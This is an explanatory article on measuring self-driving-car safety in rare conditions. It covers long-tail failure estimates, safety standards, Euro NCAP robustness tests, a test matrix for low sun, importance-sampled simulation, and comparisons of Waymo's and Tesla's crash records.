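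Suppose a fleet has logged 5,000 objects lying in its lane, one every 2,000 miles, and 400 kinds of object appear in the log only once. The chance that the next object is of a new kind is 400/5,000, or 8%, so the fleet will meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles. The estimate holds only for similar roads and seasons, and it leaves out objects that nobody noticed. It also depends on how staff sort the records, because counting armchairs as sofas reduces the number of kinds seen once. The car may handle a new kind of object well.

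### Why repairs bring shrinking gains

Developers usually repair the most common failures first. How much this helps depends on how quickly frequency falls from the common failures to the rare ones. In the table, there are a million kinds of failure. The second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Before any repairs, the car fails once every 10,000 miles.

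| Kinds repaired, commonest first | Failures remaining | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 80% | 12,600 |
| 100 | 64% | 15,600 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 20,800 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 31,300 |

The first ten repairs remove 20% of the failures. The next 90 remove 16%, the next 900 another 16%, and the next 9,000 another 16%. With a lighter tail, in which each kind of failure is half as common as the one before, the first ten repairs would remove 99.9%.

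Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, its developers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After the same distance, its developers have seen 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

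Both developers have recorded about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so their failure rates look the same. But the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be a new kind, which is the share of surprises that are the only ones of their kind, differs between them. It is close to zero for the first log, where almost no kind appears only once, and 99% for the second, where about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind. A real developer could use its own log in the same way to find out how heavy its tail is. Koopman put a question mark beside "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and without such data it remains uncertain whether the distribution is heavy-tailed.

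His second example also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, so it understates the gain if repairs generalise to related kinds. But repairs may achieve less than he assumed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining may not fix even a known problem, and cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

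### Known hazards and the argument for safety

Test miles alone can't show how well a system handles rare situations, so a careful assessor first asks which hazards the developer knows about. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as an undamaged camera facing the sun. The standard divides driving situations into four areas.

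| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian in clear daylight | A low sun hides the pedestrian |
| Unknown | A strange object that the car would avoid anyway | A conflict between two duties that no one has discovered |

Engineers try to shrink the known unsafe area by redesigning the system or restricting where it drives, and the unknown unsafe area by testing to find new hazards. Passing the tests for known hazards is good evidence that the system handles them, but engineers can only estimate the size of the unknown unsafe area. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise industry safety standards for concentrating on specific, identified hazards, because many more things can go wrong when a vehicle drives without a human in an open world.

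UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular road tests. For low sun, a developer might claim that the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The developer would then need evidence that the software detects a blinded camera in time, that the car then slows, and that drivers behind can cope with the braking. An assessor might find that all the camera tests used a clean windscreen, so the evidence wouldn't cover glare through a dirty one.

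A sound safety case shows that the developer has considered the hazards and that the evidence fits the argument, but it can still rest on wrong assumptions about the road. Koopman (2024), principal author of UL 4600, points out that a British defence standard ties the safety case to "a given operating environment". Public roads, however, keep changing, and nobody can describe them completely.

### Catalogues of imagined cases

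The next step is to turn the hazards into scenarios. Mcity (2019), the University of Michigan's centre for automated vehicles, proposed a three-part test covering the situations behind the most common crashes, ordinary driving skills, and corner cases that push the car to its limits. Koopman, Kane and Black use "corner case" to mean a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian.

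Catalogues based on human crashes miss situations that people handle easily. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Human drivers see people in yellow more easily, so crash records would give little reason to test for it.

A catalogue of test scenarios becomes less informative with repeated use. If engineers fix the software until it passes all 500 scenarios, they have removed the faults that the catalogue can reveal, but the car may still fail when a pedestrian in one of them starts half a metre further left. Assessors can reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and adding new ones after each round of repairs.

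### What a track test can show

On a test track, an assessor can check a real car with its real sensors. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, tests automatic braking with dummies of adults and children. But Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that strong results under tightly controlled conditions don't necessarily carry over to traffic. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP's tests have therefore included variations called robustness layers, such as a different starting position for the dummy or a bin beside its path. For layers that test the car's decisions, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the prediction using a randomly chosen layer.

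The random choice makes it harder to tune a car for one exact test, but the scoring gives carmakers little incentive to pass the robustness layers. In the tests of frontal collisions, about 80% of the score comes from the standard range of conditions, 10% from an extended range and 10% from the robustness layers.

One test has a child dummy walk out from behind parked vehicles. In Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the car passes 1 metre from the larger parked vehicle. The variations include starting the dummy 25% closer, having it walk out between the two parked vehicles, and swapping the vehicles' order. Palao and colleagues' draft test matrix lists dummy speeds of 5 to 8 km/h.

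The dummy's speed greatly affects whether a car can stop in time. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the impact point is the middle of its front, the dummy has to cover about 1.9 metres after it comes into view. At 5 km/h this takes 1.4 seconds. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at up to about 50 km/h could stop in time. If the dummy moves at 8 km/h, the limit falls to about 20 km/h. For a child running at 3 metres a second (11 km/h), it is only 8 km/h. Passing with a walking dummy is therefore weak evidence that a car would stop for a child chasing a ball. The tester also sets the car's approach speed, so the test can't show whether the car would have slowed down before the child appeared.

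The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organization funded by insurers, also runs a test in which a child dummy emerges from behind parked vehicles. In 2025 it reported that reflective clothing, which helps human drivers notice pedestrians, made a dummy harder for some cars' braking systems to detect.

Palao and colleagues' draft matrix includes low sun for nearly every type of frontal collision. Euro NCAP's July 2026 bulletin has only two glare conditions, both at night, and in both the glare comes from the headlights of a stopped oncoming car.

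### A test matrix for low sun

An assessor could fill this gap by testing combinations of sun height, road surface, target and speed. With three values for each, there are 81 combinations, but the nine below include every pair of values once. For example, the wet road appears with each sun height, each target and each speed. The sun is straight ahead in all nine.

| Test | Sun height | Road surface | Target | Speed |
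|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4° | Dry asphalt | Adult in a dark coat | 30 km/h |
| 2 | 4° | Wet asphalt | Child behind a parked van | 50 km/h |
| 3 | 4° | Pale concrete | Sofa | 70 km/h |
| 4 | 10° | Dry asphalt | Child behind a parked van | 70 km/h |
| 5 | 10° | Wet asphalt | Sofa | 30 km/h |
| 6 | 10° | Pale concrete | Adult in a dark coat | 50 km/h |
| 7 | 20° | Dry asphalt | Sofa | 50 km/h |
| 8 | 20° | Wet asphalt | Adult in a dark coat | 70 km/h |
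| 9 | 20° | Pale concrete | Child behind a parked van | 30 km/h |

The surface matters because wet asphalt can reflect the sun into the camera from below, while pale concrete changes how well the target stands out. The table gives the car's speed 100 metres before the target, and the car may slow down after that. In test 4 it must slow down before the child appears, because a car still travelling at 70 km/h at that point couldn't stop in time, even if she was walking.

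The assessor should record when the car detects the target, when it reports that its camera is blinded, and when it brakes, because a car that slows when blinded can pass without detecting the adult. Each test also needs a comparison run with the sun behind the car. If the car fails to detect the sofa in both runs, the problem probably isn't glare.

Even this small matrix takes a long time to test. At a latitude of 45 degrees near the equinox, the setting sun drops by almost 11 degrees an hour. It stays within a 2-degree band for about 11 minutes, long enough for perhaps four runs. Ten repeats of each test would take at least eight clear evenings, not counting the comparison runs. Running all 81 combinations ten times would take about 68 clear evenings.

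Even if all ten runs of a test pass, the failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The nine tests can reveal a fault that appears only when two conditions combine, such as a wet road and a sofa, but they may miss one that requires three. For instance, none of them combines the adult in a dark coat, a wet road and the lowest sun. The tests also don't vary the dirt on the windscreen.

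### Simulating the rest

Engineers can simulate the other 72 combinations without waiting for sunset. They can also simulate scenes that can't be staged on a track. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Engineers can use written prompts to change the weather and time of day, or to create a whole scene, such as an elephant in the road or a flooded street with floating furniture. They can also move other road users, or test what would have happened if the car had driven differently. The model generates both camera images and lidar data, which matters for a car that relies on both.

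Waymo says that Genie's training on a large and varied set of videos lets it simulate events the fleet has never recorded. This is an advantage over replaying old drives. But avoiding a generated elephant shows only that the software can handle the elephant as generated. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data.

Glare is especially hard to simulate because it depends on the particular lens and the dirt in front of it. A generated sunset can look convincing to a person and still scatter too little light over a pedestrian. In the earlier example, scattered light with a luminance of 1,500 left the wall behind the pedestrian only 12.5% brighter than her coat. If the simulator used 1,000 instead, the wall would be 18% brighter, and the detector would have an easier task than on the road.

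The assessor can use the track runs to check the simulator. Suppose the car misses the target in nine of 90 track runs, but in only two when the same 90 runs are simulated. The simulator is then probably too easy, and the assessor shouldn't trust its results for the untested combinations. This comparison works for low sun but not for an elephant on the road, because testers can't stage enough real encounters.

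More computing power doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to simulate. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that developers still need to observe real roads to learn which rare events matter, although they can do much of this using human-driven cars.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

Random simulation wastes most of its runs. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another, where almost every combination of distance and speed is safe and only sudden braking near the limit causes a crash. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator, then gives each resulting crash less weight to correct for this:

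weight = chance of the conditions in real traffic / chance in the simulation

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one of every 100,000 real encounters, and the system being tested crashes in 2% of those. The true risk is one crash in 5 million encounters, so a simulator that samples encounters at their real frequency would need about 500 million runs to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator includes violent braking in half its runs, 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of violent braking divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Adding up the weights and dividing by 10,000 gives the true risk of one in 5 million.

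The gain is so large here because the example specifies in advance what causes the crashes. A real assessor has to search for the dangerous conditions. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) describes a method that adapts its sampling as it finds those conditions. On a simulated highway, the method was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling.

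The result is only as accurate as the estimate of how often the conditions occur in real traffic. If violent braking is ten times as common as the assessor assumed, the crash risk in this example is ten times as high. The method also can't assign a risk to something missing from the simulator.

### When a small error is the dangerous one

Many tests of learned planners, including WOD-E2E, score the planned path by comparing it with a recorded or highly rated one. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores reveal danger. They had people compare each planner's path with the expert driver's in 151 WOD-E2E scenes and judge whether the difference added a threat. The researchers then classified the threats into 32 types with the help of AI models, and people reviewed the results.

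| Planner | Average distance from expert's path over 5 seconds | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert on average but added threats most often. It added collision threats nearly twice as often as RAP, which strayed furthest from the expert. A high rater feedback score from WOD-E2E didn't rule out threats either, as 40% of the highest-scoring tenth of paths added one.

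The 65% isn't a crash rate, because the reviewers had instructions to include any plausible future risk, and the 32 types include poor driving quality as well as collisions. Judging threats is also partly subjective. The three researchers who labelled Poutine's paths agreed in 79% of scenes, and reviewers from outside the project were less consistent. Sun and colleagues also had to build their own version of Poutine because its developers hadn't released the code, though their version scored close to the original's base version. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but average distance is still a poor measure of safety, since the planner with the most collision threats scored best on it.

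## Comparing the records of the systems on the road

Every test described so far uses hazards that someone chose. Road records also include hazards nobody thought of, but they rarely show why a car failed. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a driverless crash rate.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. The edition with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Press reports cite 170 million miles, a figure from the edition with data through December 2025. In that edition, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers.

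The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and how many Waymo had, whoever was at fault. The intervals follow from the counts if crashes are independent and the human figure is exact.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
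| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, at an intersection with another vehicle | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. The reduction for pedestrians would be 89%.

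Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

Waymo staff chose the benchmark and did the calculations. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which introduced much of the method, lists seven authors, all with Waymo addresses. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the work, but outsiders have to trust the company's mileage figures.

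The pedestrian row is the most relevant to the case of the child behind the parked van. People often step into the road without warning, and a fleet that responded badly to them would very likely have had more than seven of these crashes. But Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven involved children or a blocked view, so the figure can't show whether its cars slow down early enough for someone they can't yet see.

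### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, addressed the reporting problem in *Rise of the machines* by removing minor crashes from the automated cars' record rather than raising the human crash rate. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes that remained, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

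Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Two of the three researchers have co-written guidance on such studies with Waymo staff, and the mileage again came from Waymo, but the researchers judged the crashes themselves.

The study can't confirm the pedestrian result. It found one pedestrian crash where human drivers would have had about four, so the true rate could be from 97% lower to 69% higher than for human drivers. It found three cyclist crashes, slightly more than expected, and the true rate could be from 62% lower than for human drivers to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times the distance.

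The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. With the correction for unreported crashes removed, Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same as the IIHS figure. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure is 4.56 and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, since dense streets have more crashes. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS method.

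Robotaxis often drive empty, which also complicates the comparison. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so fewer people could get hurt. A smaller share of crashes injure someone when the car is driverless than when a human is driving, and Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on the federal crash reports, attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the benefit.

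The average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that Waymo took part in, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. That comparison excludes older cars, but nobody has an equivalent figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

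Taken together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets.

### How a good average can hide a rare failure

Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle many of the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This argument is convincing for situations that a large fleet meets every day, such as another driver running a red light, but it doesn't work for the long tail of rare situations.

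Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per 100 million miles in some unusual situation, or about three over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were ten times worse in that situation, they would have about 27. The 24 extra crashes would raise Waymo's total from 183 to 207 and lower its overall reduction from 82% to 80%. Few people would notice the change, and it could just as easily be due to chance.

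The crash comparison leaves out some failures. It doesn't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or one that drives into a closed freeway lane, since it covers only surface streets. Most of the faults behind Waymo's recalls could therefore have continued for years without changing the figures above.

The record is more informative about solid objects such as the sofa. Hitting one hard usually counts as a single-vehicle crash, and Waymo had two of those with injuries where human drivers would have had 72. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and found a similar pattern. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large, depending on how serious a crash had to be to be included. A language model sorted the crash descriptions, and its known errors would have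 made this difference look smaller than it is. However, about four-fifths of the driverless incidents were Waymo's, so the two comparisons mostly cover the same cars.

Waymo's crash record does not show that its cars recognise strange objects better than people do. Many single-vehicle crashes by human drivers involve alcohol, speeding or falling asleep, and a car that avoids those faults will have fewer such crashes even if unfamiliar objects confuse it. Waymo's low-speed collisions with chains, gates and a utility pole caused no reported injuries, so they are missing from the injury counts.

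### Crashes at dusk and in bright sun

The best-known result on light comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They collected 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles (1,099 with Level 4 systems and 1,001 with Level 2) and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven vehicles. A matched case-control study compares cases with controls that are similar in certain respects, which makes the other differences easier to see. Level 4 vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human-driven vehicles in most conditions, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and about twice as high when turning. The researchers suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, but they didn't test this explanation.

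The dawn and dusk figure is much weaker than it sounds. According to the study's supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding used only 548 Level 4 crashes in the matched analysis, and about 14 of them (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk.

The unmatched data showed the opposite. Dawn and dusk accounted for 4.9% of the human crashes, so the unmatched odds for Level 4 vehicles were about half those for human drivers. Matching can legitimately reverse a result if the two groups drive in different places or at different times, but a tenfold change means the finding depends heavily on how the researchers chose the matches.

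They also had no mileage figures for each light condition. If a company tests its cars mostly in the early evening, more of their crashes will happen at dusk, however well the cameras work. In the supplement, the researchers call a direct comparison of the two kinds of crash "still not viable" because exposure is so unbalanced. Companies also had to report minor contacts that human drivers would seldom mention to the police. The data are old for this field, since the California reports end in June 2023.

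Even a solid result for dusk wouldn't show how glare affects the systems, because much of dawn and dusk is twilight, when the sun is below the horizon. A crash with the sun a few degrees above the horizon would normally be recorded as a daylight crash.

Bright sun is risky for human drivers too. In *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (2017), Redelmeier and Raza studied nearly 7,000 people hospitalized after a crash. They compared the weather at each crash with the weather at the same place and hour a week earlier and a week later, which controls for many differences between drivers and roads. The risk of a life-threatening crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight, with a 95% interval of 9% to 24%.

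The increase was largest in the early afternoon, when the sun is high, so glare through the windscreen is unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers suspected that bright light makes drivers misjudge distance. The 16% compares people driving in sunshine with people driving in other weather, while the 5.25 compares automated cars with human-driven ones at dusk, so the two figures can't be used to show that the sun affects automated cars more than human drivers.

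No published study, including the newer ones, appears to give a crash rate for any automated car in low sun. Teoh and colleagues grouped dawn and dusk with daylight. They found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but they had no mileage by light condition and warned against reading this as a difference in risk. A robotaxi service that is busy on weekend nights would have a high share of night-time crashes even if it drove equally well at all hours. Jang used lighting only as a control variable.

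### What separates Tesla's record from Waymo's

Arguments about rules and learning often turn into comparisons of Tesla and Waymo. The federal investigation into Tesla's system in poor visibility covers nine crashes, and Waymo has no comparable case. Here are the main differences that could affect how often each company has a glare crash on its record.

| | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Waymo robotaxi |
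|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Learned parts | A network replaced most of the hand-written driving code in 2024 | Learned perception, prediction and planning, with a separate layer that checks the path |
| Human supervision | A driver must watch at all times | No driver; remote staff give advice |
| Operating area | Most roads where an owner chooses to use it | Mapped areas of selected cities |
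| Crashes the company must report | Those with a death, hospital transport, airbag deployment or vulnerable road user | The same, plus tow-aways and many minor crashes |
| Mileage in low sun | Not public | Not public |

Neither company says what share of its software is learned, and both systems now rely mostly on neural networks. If Waymo has fewer glare crashes, the simplest explanation is its lidar. Mapped streets and lower speeds may help too. Waymo's planner could be better, worse or irrelevant, and one comparison between two systems that differ in all these ways can't show which.

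Supervision can completely hide a difference in how many hazards two systems miss. Suppose Tesla's system misses ten hazards per million miles in low sun and the driver catches nine of them, while Waymo's misses one and has no driver to catch it. Both would have one crash per million miles.

Incident counts are worse than rates for comparing systems, because they depend on how far each fleet has driven. Suppose 1% of each fleet's miles are in low sun, and both systems average one glare crash per 10 million of those miles. A fleet that has driven 5 billion miles would have about five glare crashes. Waymo's 271 million miles would include only 2.7 million in low sun, so it would have a 76% chance of having none. Someone comparing five crashes with none would probably blame the first system's design, even though both systems have the same glare crash rate.

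A mileage figure is only useful for calculating an incident rate if it covers the same driving as the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined reports from a public database of AI incidents with 23.4 million automated miles in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time and the rate per mile fell, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The incidents came from several places, while the mileage covered only California, so the resulting rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles doesn't describe any real fleet.

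The federal crash reports are also easy to misread. Jang found that Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in 2023, described driverless operation differently on the form. Someone who selected only the crashes listed as having no operator would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from anyone else. Tow-away counts are misleading too. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. This is mainly because companies tow cars that can't continue by themselves, even after minor damage. NHTSA is cautious with its own data. Its presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) gives descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

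Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi service should eventually allow a better comparison, since it removes one difference between the systems, the supervising driver. For now, the mileage needed for that comparison is missing, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). There also appear to be no public figures on how Tesla's service handles glare or novel objects.

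Chinese robotaxi operators don't report their crashes in China to NHTSA. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) analyses emergency braking by driverless taxis in China, along with Californian crash reports and questionnaires. It lists "adverse environments" among the risk factors, a category too broad to isolate the risk from low sun or a sofa in the road.

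### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would compare a planner made of hand-written rules with a learned one, using the same car and sensors. Both planners would get their input from the same perception software and face the same rare scenes in a closed-loop test. Neither team could see the scenes in advance. The assessor would have to count needless braking as well as collisions, because otherwise a planner that stopped for everything would score best.

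Repeating the test with the lidar switched off would also show how much the sensors matter. These are invented results for 1,000 low-sun scenes.

| Planner | Collisions with cameras only | Collisions with cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 60 | 15 |
| Learned | 40 | 10 |

In this example, the learned planner reduces collisions by a third, and adding lidar reduces them by three-quarters. Someone who compared only a learned planner on cameras (40 collisions) with a hand-written one on cameras and lidar (15) would wrongly conclude that hand-written rules cope better with glare.

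Using identical scenes also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that, with cameras only, both planners crash in 30 scenes, the hand-written planner alone crashes in another 30, and the learned planner alone crashes in another ten. If the planners were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 450 tests. Without matched scenes, the same totals of 60 collisions against 40 would be much weaker evidence.

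An end-to-end system complicates the design because it has no separate planner to swap. The assessor would have to compare whole systems, built for the same sensors by two teams with access to the same recordings. That would show which system drives better, but it would not separate the effects of planning from those of perception.

Nobody appears to have published the full comparison. The nuPlan and interPlan studies come closest, since they tested rule-based and learned planners on the same scenes in closed loop. Both gave every planner an accurate list of nearby objects, so they tested how planners handle situations like a blocked lane, but not perception failures like a blinded camera.

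Tesla may already have the data for a rougher version. When it replaced its hand-written driving code in 2024, many of its customers kept the same cars, cameras and commutes. Tesla could count crashes and driver interventions per mile when the sun was low and ahead, before and after the change. Drivers may have paid less attention as the system improved, and any changes to perception in the same update would also make the result harder to interpret. This comparison would still remove most of the differences in the Tesla and Waymo table, but Tesla doesn't appear to have published one.
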